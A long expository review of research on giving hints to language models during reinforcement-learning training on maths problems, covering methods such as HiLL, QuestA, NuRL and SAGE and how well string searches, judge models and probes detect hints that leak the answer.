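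The bound applies to total reliance, not to the average obtained by dividing by length. For example, a 400-token solution with a reliance of 0.1 per token has a transfer weight of 0.72, so the hint keeps most of its reward. But the total reliance is 40, and the bound then guarantees a success rate of only about 10⁻¹⁸. The per-token average may still be a useful training signal, but the proof doesn't establish that.

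### Two hints for a moving line segment

In one problem that Xia and colleagues publish, a segment AB of length 1 slides along the x-axis. A line joins the point P(0, 1) to A, and another joins Q(1, 2) to B. The student has to find the curve traced by R, where the two lines meet.

If A is (a, 0), then B is (a + 1, 0). The lines are y = 1 − x/a and y = 2 − 2(x − 1)/a. They meet at (a + 2, −2/a), and eliminating a gives y(x − 2) = −2.

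The HiLL teacher's 18-word hint suggests writing the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating the parameter. A teacher trained without the transfer weight wrote a 108-word hint that gives the coordinates of A and B and specifies which equations the student should write down. The published success rates are 0.13 with the short hint and 0.38 with the long one, which correspond to one and three successes in a group of eight.

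Their signal scores are 0.66 and 0.98. For the short hint to earn more, its transfer weight must be larger by a factor of 0.98 / 0.66, or about 1.49. With T at 0.3, its reliance per token must therefore be lower by at least:

0.3 × log(1.49) = 0.12

The rounded success rates give signal scores of 0.67 and 0.98 and a difference of 0.11. The condition is demanding because, over a 400-token solution, it amounts to a difference of 48 in total log probability. The researchers don't report the reliance of either hint, so we can't tell whether the short one would have won. The hints also came from separate training runs, each with its own student, so they never competed.

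The short hint's reward is also very noisy. If its true success rate is one in eight, all eight attempts will fail 34% of the time, and the hint will get no reward. When just one attempt succeeds, the estimate of reliance depends on a single solution.

### Did the transfer weight help?

The table gives the student's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, always without hints.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
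|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| HiLL without the transfer weight | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

The transfer weight accounts for 0.9 of HiLL's 2.7-point advantage over plain GRPO on Llama, and for 1.5 of 3.1 points on Qwen. It also raised the average on two benchmarks outside mathematics, by 0.8 and 1.8 points. During training, reliance climbed steadily without the weight and stayed low with it. The hints became shorter and contained fewer mathematical expressions. On Llama, HiLL did better with the weight than without it at all three values of T that Xia and colleagues tried.

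I would treat the size of these gains with some caution, because the researchers report one result per method and chose the best of the checkpoints saved every 50 steps by its benchmark score. HiLL's training steps also took 3.8 times as long as plain GRPO's on Llama and 2.6 times on Qwen, so part of its advantage might disappear if both had the same computing time. The comparison with and without the transfer weight is fairer, since both versions generate and test hints.

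Useful training data doesn't always have low reliance. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) let a tutor with the reference solution interrupt a 30B model whenever its reasoning stalled. The tutor cut the reasoning back to the last useful step and inserted a hint in the model's own style. The hinted reasoning was more surprising than the unedited reasoning, at 0.38 against 0.25 per token. Yet a 4B student trained on the edited collection scored 64.4% on AIME problems, compared with 60.6% for one trained on the unedited reasoning.

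This result doesn't directly contradict Xia and colleagues, because Mahdavi and colleagues measured surprise with the 30B model's base version rather than the student, and their student never saw a hint in its prompt. Instead, it learned to write similar hints to itself at difficult points. But the result suggests that some unfamiliar steps are worth learning, as the rank-based measure also implies.

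### A conceptual hint that contains the answer

The other published problem shows that low reliance is a poor guard against leakage. In trapezoid ABCD, the parallel sides are AB = 33 and CD = 21, the other two sides are 10 and 14, and the angles at A and B are acute. The student has to find the shorter diagonal.

Take AD = 14 and BC = 10, and draw a line from D parallel to BC, meeting AB at E. Then DE = 10 and AE = 33 − 21 = 12. In triangle ADE, the law of cosines gives:

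cos A = (14² + 12² − 10²) / (2 × 14 × 12) = 240 / 336 = 5/7

In triangle ABD, it gives:

BD² = 33² + 14² − 2 × 33 × 14 × 5/7 = 1089 + 196 − 660 = 625

So BD is 25. The other diagonal is √1057, or about 32.5, so BD is the shorter one. Swapping the sides of 10 and 14 only reflects the figure.

The HiLL teacher's hint includes a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and the statement that the result is "just above 25". This gives away the answer, 25, although "just above" is slightly wrong. It also supplies the 12, which the student would otherwise have to work out. Xia and colleagues nevertheless present the hint as conceptual guidance that leaves the calculation to the student. They tell the teacher not to use specific numerical values, and their rules make any hint that leaks the answer invalid. They don't explain how they detect leaks, but the student attempted the problem with this hint, so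 it must have passed, though a simple string search for the answer would have flagged it.

The transfer weight could also miss the leak, because reliance measures only the student's solution, not the hint itself. If the student draws the triangle, does the calculation and reaches 25, its solution may be nearly as probable without the hint, and the leak would then barely affect the score.

Even outright copying can carry only a small penalty. Suppose the student writes 400 tokens of reasoning it could have written anyway, gets stuck, and copies the answer "25" from the hint. If the hint raises the probability of that token from 1% to 90%, the total reliance is 4.5, or 0.011 per token. The transfer weight is then 0.96, so copying reduces the teacher's reward by only 4%. An honest hint that raises the success rate from 1% to 37.5% must have a total reliance of at least 3.6, so it could score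 almost the same on this measure.

Harmless wording can raise reliance. Xia and colleagues found that introducing the hint with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you" led the student to begin its solutions with "Given the hint". That opening is improbable without a hint, however good the reasoning that follows. They removed the introduction and placed the hint after the question.

The leaked answer didn't help much here. The student succeeded in one of eight attempts with it, compared with four of eight with a 97-word hint that set out the triangle and the law of cosines. The words "just above" may have led the student away from the right answer. A tutor's designer would probably object to both hints, because the shorter one leaks the answer and the longer one plans most of the solution.

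Adding a maximum over tokens, like the one in Cetin and colleagues' reward, would make a copied "25" stand out more. But it would also penalize an honest solution for its one surprising step, such as drawing the line from D, and the surprising step is often the one most worth teaching.

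## How much can a hint reveal and still be useful?

Penalizing reliance made Xia and colleagues' hints shorter, but a hint's length doesn't reliably indicate how much it reveals, since the shortest hint for the algebra problem is "23". It is better to compare how much of the solution each hint leaves to the student.

| The hint reveals | Example |
|---|---|
| A concept | "The square of a sum has a middle term." |
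| A plan | "Square both sides, then remove the middle term." |
| A first step | "(x + 1/x)² = 25" |
| Most of the solution | "x² + 2 + 1/x² = 25" |
| The answer | "23" |

The more a hint reveals, the more likely the student is to succeed while it can see the hint, but that success is weak evidence of what it will solve later without one. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems. Before this training, the model succeeded in 57% of attempts without hints and 90% with the first half of the reference solution in its prompt. Yet after 2,000 training steps with half-solutions, it averaged 60.3% on five benchmarks when tested without hints, compared with 60.4% after 2,000 training steps without hints.

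### How the solve rate rises

Li and colleagues cut each reference solution at a fixed share of its length and sampled eight attempts at each of 26,041 problems. The average solve rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Share of solution shown | Average solve rate | Problems never solved | Problems always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 3,812 | 6,391 |
| 10% | 58% | 3,589 | 6,506 |
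| 25% | 61% | 3,155 | 7,159 |
| 50% | 90% | 143 | 17,741 |

The second quarter of a solution helps a stuck student far more than the first, probably because written solutions often begin by restating the problem or setting up notation.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, varied the amount more finely. They wanted to predict how large models would do on a test from small models that score near zero on it, and hints make the test easy enough for small models to get something right. They tried three kinds of help:

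- **Truncation** gives the student the first part of a solution.
- **Masking** gives it the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden.
- **Logit mixing** adds a stronger model's scores for each possible next token to the student's own, so that the stronger model steers what the student writes.

With truncation, the solve rate barely moved until most of the solution was visible. With masking, it rose steadily as more was revealed, perhaps because even a heavily masked solution shows some words from the later steps. In both cases, giving more help had much the same effect as using a larger student. This pattern was regular enough to help predict the performance of larger models. With logit mixing, the scores of models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ to within 3 percentage points. A prediction from the same models' unaided scores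 was 13 points too low.

### Why the answer has to come out first

If a solution contains the answer, masking some of its words mostly determines how often the student can see the answer. If the answer is visible half the time and students copy it whenever they can, every student that can't solve the problem alone scores 50%, no matter how close it was to a solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this kind of help as a control. Forecasts based on the resulting scores were very poor, and they proved that no forecasting method could extract more information from such scores than from unaided ones.

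The researchers therefore removed the answers. For each problem, a frontier model wrote solutions until ten passed a correctness check. A model then rewrote each one, with instructions to stop before the final step and never state the answer. The researchers searched the rewritten solutions for the answer's text and found it in 19 of 600 solutions to AIME problems and 158 of 1,760 solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. When they read these matches, only 4 of the AIME solutions and 2 of the Humanity's Last Exam solutions gave the answer away. In the rest, the same characters appeared for another reason, for example as an intermediate value or part of a longer number.

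They removed answers less thoroughly on a third test, GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They deleted the line that gives the final answer, but replaced other occurrences of the answer only when truncating solutions. A masked solution could still show the answer in its last calculation, so some of the success with masked hints on GSM8K may come from copying.

Some students can do little with a solution once the answer is removed. On GSM8K, models trained with less than 10²² operations scored at most 12% even when truncation left in the whole solution and only the answer was blanked out. These models had no training in following instructions, which may be part of the reason.

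### Four kinds of hint

In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured what student models learn from different amounts of help. In their method, NuRL, the student writes its own hints before training. Given a question and the answer, it explains why the answer is right, then condenses the explanation into a hint. During training, it attempts each problem eight times. If all eight attempts fail, it makes eight more, seven of them with the hint. The student never gets hints on the benchmarks.

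The researchers compared four kinds of help. Their example asks what percentage of the balls handed out to three football teams are yellow.

| Kind | What the student gets |
|---|---|
| Abstract cue | Advice to count the yellow balls, count all the balls and divide |
| Partial steps | The first quarter of the steps, including 72 × 4 = 288 yellow balls |
| Explanation | Every calculation, ending with 14.35% |
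| Answer | "14.35%", with a warning not to accept it blindly |

Scores on tests without hints fell in the same order. Partial steps led to slightly lower scores than abstract cues, and explanations led to lower scores still. Giving the answer hurt scores badly, despite the warning, because the student learned to repeat the number it was given.

This ranking doesn't isolate the effect of how much is revealed. The explanations replaced the student's failed attempts instead of being added to its prompt, so the student trained on reasoning written by a model that knew the answer. Lee and colleagues' experiment showed that such reasoning can do harm when it mentions the answer early. Chen and colleagues found a similar fault in some of their explanations, which switch methods because the result doesn't match the known answer.

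An "abstract" cue can also reveal a lot. One of their questions is about the most heat that the electrolysis of water can take in, with 237, 286, 163 and 49 kJ as the options. The student's cue is to find the difference between the total energy needed to split water and the useful energy. Those two quantities are 286 and 237 kJ, which are both among the options, so a student that recognizes them only has to subtract.

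More specific hints from a stronger model worked better than the student's own. In one problem, two dice determine the position of a line that cuts a circle. The student's own hint is that the chord's length depends on the line's distance from the centre. The hint from OpenAI's o4-mini gives formulas for the length and the distance, and includes an instruction to count the pairs of dice rolls that fit. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks.

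| Training | Llama, 3B | OctoThinker, 3B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 35.9 | 42.6 | 79.3 |
| NuRL, student's own cues | 37.5 | 44.4 | 80.1 |
| NuRL, o4-mini's cues | 39.3 | 45.7 | 80.7 |

So the vaguest hint isn't necessarily the best. But o4-mini is also more likely to get the mathematics right, and the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of detail. On a harder set of competition problems, o4-mini's cues gave Llama no advantage over plain GRPO (both 4.0%), while Llama's own cues raised the score to 4.5%.

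Chen and colleagues also argue that hints raise the limit of what a student can solve. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a student trained with plain GRPO answered 63.4% of questions correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts, and training with o4-mini's cues raised this to 95.2%. However, GPQA is multiple choice, and a student guessing at random among four options would almost certainly find the right one within 1,024 attempts. The increase may therefore mean only that the student's answers became more varied.

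### Raising the level only after failure

In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept the answer out of their hints and compared three levels of detail. In their method, SAGE, the student writes the hints from a reference solution and rewrites them during training as it improves.

One problem is to find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7.

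- **Level 1** says to write both numerals as ordinary expressions in b.
- **Level 2** adds that a number dividing both expressions also divides any combination of them, including one that cancels b.
- **Level 3** writes out the combination, (9b + 7) − 9(b + 7), and tells the student to list the divisors of the resulting constant.

The constant is −56, so b + 7 must be a divisor of 56 larger than 16. That leaves 28 and 56, which give bases 21 and 49 and a sum of 70. Even at level 3 the student has to do this last part itself.

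SAGE starts each problem with no hint. If every attempt fails, it samples a new group of attempts with a level 1 hint, and keeps raising the level until an attempt succeeds or it reaches level 3. SAGE-Light, a version that uses less compute, raises a problem's hint level by one whenever the student solved it in fewer than 35% of attempts in the previous pass through the data.

Liao and colleagues show that the ideal hint for GRPO brings the solve rate to one half. A student can meet this target either by reasoning well half the time or by copying half the time, and Xia and colleagues' signal score has the same limitation.

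The comparison of levels used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on about 4,500 problems that it had never solved in earlier training. These are its average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after 200 training steps, when tested without hints.

| Who wrote the hints | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| The student, before training | 55.6 | 54.9 | 57.0 |
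| The student, during training | 56.7 | 56.4 | 57.1 |

Training without hints reached 54.1, and every kind of hint improved on that. The levels hardly differ, scoring 56.1, 55.9 and 56.8 when averaged over the three writers. Level 2 later reached 58.3 with hints written during training, but that run lasted 400 steps, so it isn't comparable with the other levels. Choosing the level by SAGE's rule raised the score to 59.2.

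Keeping the hints up to date mattered more than their level. When the student wrote ten different hints per problem in advance, it scored 0.9 points higher than with one, but 2.0 points lower than with hints written during training.

In the main experiment, SAGE scored 23.9 with Llama and 42.3 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 21.9 and 41.1 for plain GRPO. Xia and colleagues' trained hint writer scored higher with both models, but without the transfer weight its results were close to SAGE's, although SAGE never rewards the student for writing good hints.

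### Why part of a solution can teach something

The strongest case for revealing more comes from the full version of QuestA. Li and colleagues showed the student half of each solution for the first 100 training steps and a quarter for the next 1,900. The student's average score rose from 53.1 to 63.3, while the same training without hints raised it to 60.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising on hard problems, but the partial solutions added 2.8 points. They also saved time, since the student had already reached 61.1 after 1,100 steps.

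A hint that reveals part of a solution can give the student more successes to learn from. Suppose a solution has two halves, and the student gets each right 5% of the time. Without a hint, it solves the whole problem in 0.25% of attempts, and only 2% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If the hint supplies the first half, the student succeeds in 5% of attempts, and 34% of groups contain a success.

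If training raises the student's success rate on the second half to 80%, it will solve the whole problem without a hint 4% of the time, and 28% of groups of unaided attempts will contain a success. The student can then learn the first half by ordinary trial and error. If the hint had been the answer, the student would have learned to copy it, and its unaided solve rate would still be 0.25%.

A hint stays useful only if it leaves the student work to do. Li and colleagues enforce this with a filter that keeps only problems the student solves in at most four of eight attempts when shown the partial solution. By their counts before training, only 1,853 of the 26,041 problems would pass with half the solution shown. If a partial solution gives the answer away and the student uses it, the student solves the problem too often and the filter removes it, so nobody has to check the text for leaks.

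*Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* (2026) describes a similar method, POPE, which uses the shortest opening of a human-written solution that lets the student succeed at least occasionally. The student trains on hard problems with and without these openings. It solved more of the hard problems unaided than a student trained in the standard way. When the opening made a problem much easier, the skill didn't carry over to solving the problem unaided.

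POPE attributes the benefit of hints partly to copying. The student tends to restate the partial solution in its own reasoning before continuing, and training reinforces the whole text. This makes the student more likely to write those steps, and to continue correctly from them, without the hint. A student that copies only a first step still gets practice solving the rest of the problem, which it wouldn't get if it copied the answer.

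The student also has to see the hint when it trains on solutions it wrote with that hint. When Liao and colleagues instead trained the student as if it had written those solutions from the question alone, the average score fell from 59.2 to 56.5.

### A hint for a proof

How much a hint reveals also depends on what the student has to produce. Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a function f on the positive integers. Applying f to n, f(n) times in a row, gives n² / f(f(n)), and the student has to find every possible value of f(1000). The partial solution states three facts:

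- applying f twice returns the original number;
- f leaves odd numbers unchanged;
- f either leaves an even number unchanged or swaps it with another even number.

The three statements lead almost at once to the answer, which is that f(1000) can be any positive even number. A student scored on its final answer can get full marks without knowing why any of the statements is true. If the task were to prove the result, the same hint would be a plan, because the student would still have to justify each statement.

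For a proof, a teacher can often state intermediate results and leave the student to justify them. This works less well when the main difficulty is thinking of a construction, as in the proof that there are infinitely many primes. The approach also requires a grader that reads the argument, since checking only the final answer would reward the student for copying the stated results.

### Taking the hints away

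Student models learn best when they get hints only on the problems where they need them. Chen and colleagues varied when Llama received hints, then tested it without hints on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| When the student saw hints | Score |
|---|---|
| Never (GRPO) | 56.9 |
| On every problem, from the start | 53.4 |
| On every problem, after GRPO stopped improving | 53.1 |
| Only after failure, from the start | 56.1 |
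| Only after failure, once GRPO stopped improving | 58.0 |

Giving the student hints on every problem worked worse than giving it none. Giving hints only on problems it had failed helped, but only once ordinary training had stopped improving the student, presumably because before then it could have solved some of those problems by itself with more practice.

QuestA shortens its hints on a fixed schedule. Cutting them from half of the solution to a quarter raised the score from 60.3 to 63.3, and a further stage with no hints added nothing. The gain from quarter-length hints is a little puzzling, because showing the untrained student a quarter of a solution had raised its solve rate by only about 4 points. The benefit may come from the small set of problems that the student could solve only with those opening steps.

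SAGE needs no schedule for withdrawing hints because it tries each problem without one first. Hints stop as soon as the student can solve the problem alone, and the number of hinted problems fell during training. SAGE-Light can raise a problem's hint level but never lower it, and it scored 0.4 to 1.1 points below SAGE on the three models. This gap is consistent with a benefit from withdrawing hints, but SAGE-Light also reacts more slowly when a student is stuck, which could also explain the gap. SAGE-Light took about half as long to train as SAGE.

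### Weak and strong students

A weak student fails every attempt on more problems, so it has more to gain from hints. In Liao and colleagues' main experiment, Llama never solved 40.2% of the problems during ordinary training, and SAGE reduced this to 30.0%. For Qwen3, a much stronger student, the figures were 1.3% and 1.0%. SAGE also beat GRPO on the benchmarks by more for Llama (2.0 points) than for Qwen3 (1.3 points).

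However, weak students may not need the most detailed hints on every problem. Chen and colleagues' Llama model learned more from cues than from partial steps, and SAGE uses level 3 hints only when the other levels have failed. A strong student needs no hint on most problems, and a concept or plan is a sensible first hint for the rest.

No single level of detail works best across these experiments. Neighbouring levels often differ by only a point or two, which could partly reflect variation between training runs. There is stronger evidence for letting the student try alone first, then revealing a little more each time it fails completely, and stopping at the first hint that produces some successes. If a student still fails when shown nearly the whole solution, as the smallest models did on GSM8K, an easier problem would probably teach it more than another hint.

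## How well do automatic checks detect leaked answers?

Most of the leakage rates in the earlier sections came from a program or a judge model, and they depend heavily on which one the researchers used. On about 500 problems from the same collection, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues counted leaks in 29.3% of dialogues with an untrained Qwen model, while Macina and colleagues counted leaks in 93% with the same model.

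A check can miss a leak or flag a harmless message. Its sensitivity is the share of leaks it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages it flags.

### Searching for the answer

The simplest check searches a hint for the answer itself. Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) used this check in *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback*, which studied hints in 11 languages. The teacher model saw a grade-school word problem, the student's wrong solution and the reference solution, and had instructions not to reveal the final answer. The check flagged any hint that contained the answer as a separate number. If the answer was 23, it would flag "23" but not "230".

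The highest rate was 8.3%, for an 8-billion-parameter teacher working in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. When the same teacher's instructions and hints were in English, the rate was 1.1% for the same student and problems. The rate for a 70-billion-parameter teacher never exceeded 2.2%.

These figures understate how often the hints contained the answer. The teacher wrote hints only for problems that the student got wrong, but Tonga and colleagues divided the number of leaks by the total number of problems. If the student solved half the problems alone, the share of hints with a leak would be twice the published rate. Their search pattern also seems to skip any number followed immediately by a full stop, to exclude decimals, which would make it miss answers at the end of a sentence, such as "The answer is 23."

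Even a perfect search for "23" would miss "twenty-three" and "25 − 2", and a search for the correct answer would also miss a wrong one. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' teacher gave its student 81 as the answer to the calculator problem, a search for the correct answer, 6,561, would have found nothing.

The search raises a false alarm when the same number appears for another reason, as it did in nearly all the matches that van Adrichem and colleagues read. A model had already removed the answers from those solutions, so a larger share of matches would be real leaks in ordinary hints, where leaks are more common. The search can be useless on multiple-choice questions, because a search for option A will match the word "a" in almost any English sentence.

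In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) used a check to correct hints as well as count leaks. They showed small models the right answers to questions the models had got wrong and asked them to write hints for themselves. If a hint leaked the answer, the model tried again up to three times, and then the researchers replaced any answer that remained with a placeholder. This removes "23" but can leave the calculation "25 − 2 =". The researchers acknowledge that subtle leaks may have survived and that the filter may have rejected harmless hints. The hints raised accuracy by only 4.4 points on average, so surviving leaks can't have helped very often.

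More elaborate rules can seem much better at detecting leaks than they are. Kadir wrote a program that also searches for equations, intermediate numbers, decisive operations and signs that a message has encoded the answer. He tested it on two sets of 200 messages, half of them leaks, and later ran a judge model on the same messages.

| Check | Test set | Leaks caught | Harmless messages flagged |
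|---|---|---|---|
| First rules | first | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Revised rules | first | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Revised rules | second | 0 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Judge model | first | 100 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| Judge model | second | 83 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

The first rules flagged harmless messages twice as often as leaks. Kadir then revised the rules to fit the first set. They made no mistakes on that set but caught no leaks in the second. In a separate live test of 240 conversations, the rules triggered 99 interventions but stopped none of the 12 leaks that a panel of judge models found.

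### Judge models

A judge model can recognize a paraphrase, and Kadir's judge did far better than the rules on the second set. But he designed it after both sets existed, so these aren't results on new messages.

Judges also disagree with each other. Kadir gave three Gemini models the same task and the same 480 conversations. One flagged 275 of them (57%) for leakage, another 41 (9%) and the third 16 (3%), so the leakage rate reported by a researcher who used only one could have depended heavily on which model they chose.

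Taking the majority verdict of a panel of judge models gives a more stable number, but it can miss most of the leaks. Three people rated 240 of the messages and reached a clear majority verdict on 236, judging 48 of them to be leaks. Kadir's reported error rates imply that the panel caught only 5 of those 48, with 2 false alarms among the other 188 messages. The panel found leaks in 3% of messages, and the people found them in 20%. The human raters often disagreed too, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard, but random disagreement would not explain such a large gap.

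If researchers know a judge's sensitivity, s, and its false alarm rate, f, they can correct the rate it measures, m. The judge flags s of the leaks and f of everything else, so the true rate t satisfies m = s × t + f × (1 − t). Rearranging gives:

t = (m − f) / (s − f)

With m = 0.030, s = 0.104 and f = 0.011, the corrected rate is 20%, the same rate that the people found. But the correction is fragile when sensitivity is low. The panel's sensitivity was estimated from only 48 leaks, so its true value could quite possibly be 0.20 instead of 0.104, which would make the corrected rate 10%.

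Researchers can also ask one judge several times. Suppose a judge catches a certain kind of leak 60% of the time and wrongly flags a lesson that leaks nothing 10% of the time.

| Rule | Leaks caught | Honest lessons rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 60% | 10% |
| Reject if either of two readings objects | 84% | 19% |
| Reject if at least two of three readings object | 65% | 3% |

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used the second rule for leakage in training, and Macina and colleagues used the third. The figures assume that each reading is independent, which is optimistic because a judge that doesn't regard "25 − 2" as a leak will probably accept it every time. Macina and colleagues also required their training judge to quote the teacher's offending message before it could reject a lesson for leakage. This makes false alarms easier to spot but doesn't help the judge notice subtle leaks.

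### Editors that send a hint back

A judge can also revise a hint instead of rejecting it. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) used such a judge to prepare training data for a 4-billion-parameter model that writes hints to help larger models answer multiple-choice questions about photographs.

GPT-5 wrote a hint after seeing the photograph, the question, the correct answer and the larger model's attempt. A second call to GPT-5 then edited the hint, checking that it did not reveal the answer or include unnecessary reasoning, that it avoided expressing certainty, and that it contrasted at least two plausible alternatives. The larger model then tried the question with the hint. If it failed, the process could repeat for up to three rounds.

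The editor revised 8.4% of the first drafts, and the researchers discarded the 2.6% of all proposed hints that still broke a rule at the end. A hint could also fail for being too confident or too long-winded, so neither figure is a leakage rate. GPT-5 both wrote and edited the hints, so it could easily overlook the same leak in both steps.

The small model learned to imitate the surviving hints and then trained with GRPO. Its reward was 1 if a hint turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, −0.5 if a wrong answer stayed wrong and 0 if a right answer stayed right. This reward does not penalize leaks. The small model is not given the correct answer, so it can reveal only what it works out itself, but a model that can often work out the answer would still get a higher reward by stating it. Hou and colleagues therefore checked the finished hints in two further ways.

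They read 100 of the hints alongside the questions and answer options and found none that revealed or implied the correct answer. Even if 3% of the hints leaked the answer, a sample of 100 would contain no leaks about 5% of the time, so the audit rules out frequent leaks but not occasional ones. The second check tested whether another model could recover the answer from the hint.

### Recovering the answer without the question

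An answer-recovery test shows an observer the hint but hides the question. If the observer still finds the answer more often than it would without the hint, the hint has probably leaked it. In the algebra problem, an observer could get 23 from "25 − 2" or "one short of two dozen", both of which a search would miss, but not from "Try squaring both sides."

The result depends on how strong the observer is. A weak observer may fail to decode a real leak. If the hint repeats the question, a strong observer may raise a false alarm because it can solve the problem itself, as it could after reading "You know that x + 1/x = 5, so how could you get x² + 1/x²?"

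Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, built this test into a score for explanations. A model gives an answer and an explanation, and an observer tries to predict the answer. The explanation's simulatability is the improvement in the observer's accuracy when it sees the explanation as well as the question. An explanation can raise this simply by stating the answer, so the researchers first put explanations into two groups. If the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, they count it as leaking. They then average the improvement within each group and give the two averages equal weight:

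score = ½ × improvement with leaking explanations + ½ × improvement with the others

Suppose two teachers each write 100 explanations, and the observer is right 50% of the time without an explanation. Explanations that leak the answer raise its accuracy by 50 percentage points, to 100%, and the others raise it by 10 points, to 60%.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking explanations | 80 | 20 |
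| Ordinary average improvement | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Leakage-adjusted score | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The teacher that leaks more gets a higher ordinary average. The adjusted score removes that advantage, but it doesn't give the teacher that leaks less a higher score, and leaks still account for most of the 0.30. Reporting the 0.10 and the leakage rate separately would be more informative for training a tutor.

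Lucky guesses also cause false alarms. On a yes-or-no question, an observer that learns nothing from the explanation will still be right about half the time, so about half the harmless explanations could be classed as leaking. This is much less of a problem when the answer is a number like 23.

Hase and colleagues' score measures whether the observer can predict the model's answer, right or wrong. *REV* (2022) describes a variant that measures whether the observer reaches the correct answer. This is closer to measuring a learning gain, but the variant does not adjust for leaks.

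*RORA* (2024) tries to stop leaks from raising the score at all. It trains the observer to ignore cues that would let a small model guess the answer, such as "so it must be 23", and measures how much information the explanation adds beyond them. Its scores were consistent across different observer models and agreed more closely with human ratings. But it doesn't check whether an explanation is true, so a clear argument based on a false claim can still score well.

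### The probes in Test-Time Hinting

Hou and colleagues trained three kinds of probe to choose the correct option for questions about photographs. The probes received the four answer options, with or without the hint, but not the photograph or the question. For two of the probes, the researchers trained only a classifier on top of a fixed text encoder, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers. For the third, they trained the encoder too. The table shows how often each probe chose the correct option, in percent, with 95% confidence intervals. Random guessing would score 25%. The last three columns are for hints tailored to three different models.

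| Probe | Options only | With Claude 4.5 Haiku's hints | With Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's hints | With GPT-5 Nano's hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encoder, linear classifier | 24.6 (22.0–27.1) | 22.4 (20.0–24.8) | 23.7 (21.2–26.1) | 26.1 (23.6–28.7) |
| Fixed encoder, small neural network | 25.7 (23.3–28.1) | 23.6 (20.9–26.3) | 23.4 (20.9–26.0) | 23.5 (21.0–26.1) |
| Trainable encoder | 27.4 (24.6–30.2) | 28.6 (22.1–37.8) | 23.9 (21.5–26.2) | 30.5 (22.9–37.3) |

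The hints never produced a statistically significant improvement, but two of the intervals for the most capable probe extend above 37%, so these results don't rule out a modest leak.

The probes may also have been too weak. One question asks who the three people in a fire engine are, with visitors, customers, firefighters and passengers as the options. The correct answer is visitors, and the hint starts by contrasting firefighters with visitors. An observer guessing between those two at random would be right half the time. All three published examples begin this way, by contrasting the model's original wrong answer with the correct option or a close paraphrase of it.

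These examples are successful repairs, so they may not be typical. But if many hints followed this pattern, a competent observer should have scored well above 25%. The two simpler probes reduce the text to 384 numbers before choosing, which may lose information about which options the hint mentioned. The researchers don't report the obvious control of running the probes on hints that state the answer, so it is hard to know how much to conclude from the probes' failure.

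The test also checks only for the correct answer. When Hou and colleagues asked the untrained version of their small model for hints, 6.3% of the hints clearly favoured one option despite instructions not to reveal an answer, and some of those options were wrong. A tutor that pushes students towards a wrong answer has still done their thinking for them, but neither a recovery test nor a string search would count this as a leak.

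### Why one study found 29% and another 93%

The two studies of the Qwen model used the same student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but differed in most other respects.

| | Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Macina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's instructions | Never reveal the answer | Never state the answer first, and don't name the method before the student's attempt |
| Longest dialogue | 16 turns | 22 turns |
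| Judge in the test | Gemma3-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Dialogues with leaks | 29.3% | 93% |

The instructions are unlikely to explain the gap, since the higher rate occurred with the stricter instructions. However, a 7-billion-parameter model may follow longer instructions less reliably.

The longer dialogues explain some of the difference. The teacher writes about 8 messages in 16 turns and up to 11 in 22 turns. If every message has the same chance of leaking the answer, a leak rate of 29.3% over 8 messages implies about 4.2% per message. The leak rate over 11 messages would then be 38%, still far below 93%.

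Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the judge and its definition of a leak. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' judge mainly rejects teachers that reveal too much too early, and it allows more detailed explanation when the student is stuck. Macina and colleagues' training judge also rejects questions that contain the answer and teachers that name a method before the student's first attempt. If Gemini applied similar rules in the test, a small model that tends to explain would break one of them in most conversations.

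Nobody has run both judges on the same dialogues, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the rules and how much from the models applying them. The way researchers combine verdicts can also make a difference this large. On one set of 599 messages in Kadir's data, a majority of his panel flagged 181 (30%), while at least one judge flagged 392 (65%).

### Checking each message before the student sees it

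Kadir's system uses its checks to block leaks. A language model proposes each message, and if the message fails a check for the level of help allowed in that turn, the system sends a prewritten one instead. The system also counts a crash in a model-based check as a failure, so a crash can't let an unchecked message through.

He tested several versions on the same 599 messages from a Gemini 3.5 tutor. For comparison, he also gave the prompts to a Gemini 2.5 tutor with no checks, and to a program that always sent prewritten guidance towards a smaller goal. The panel rated helpfulness from 1 to 2.

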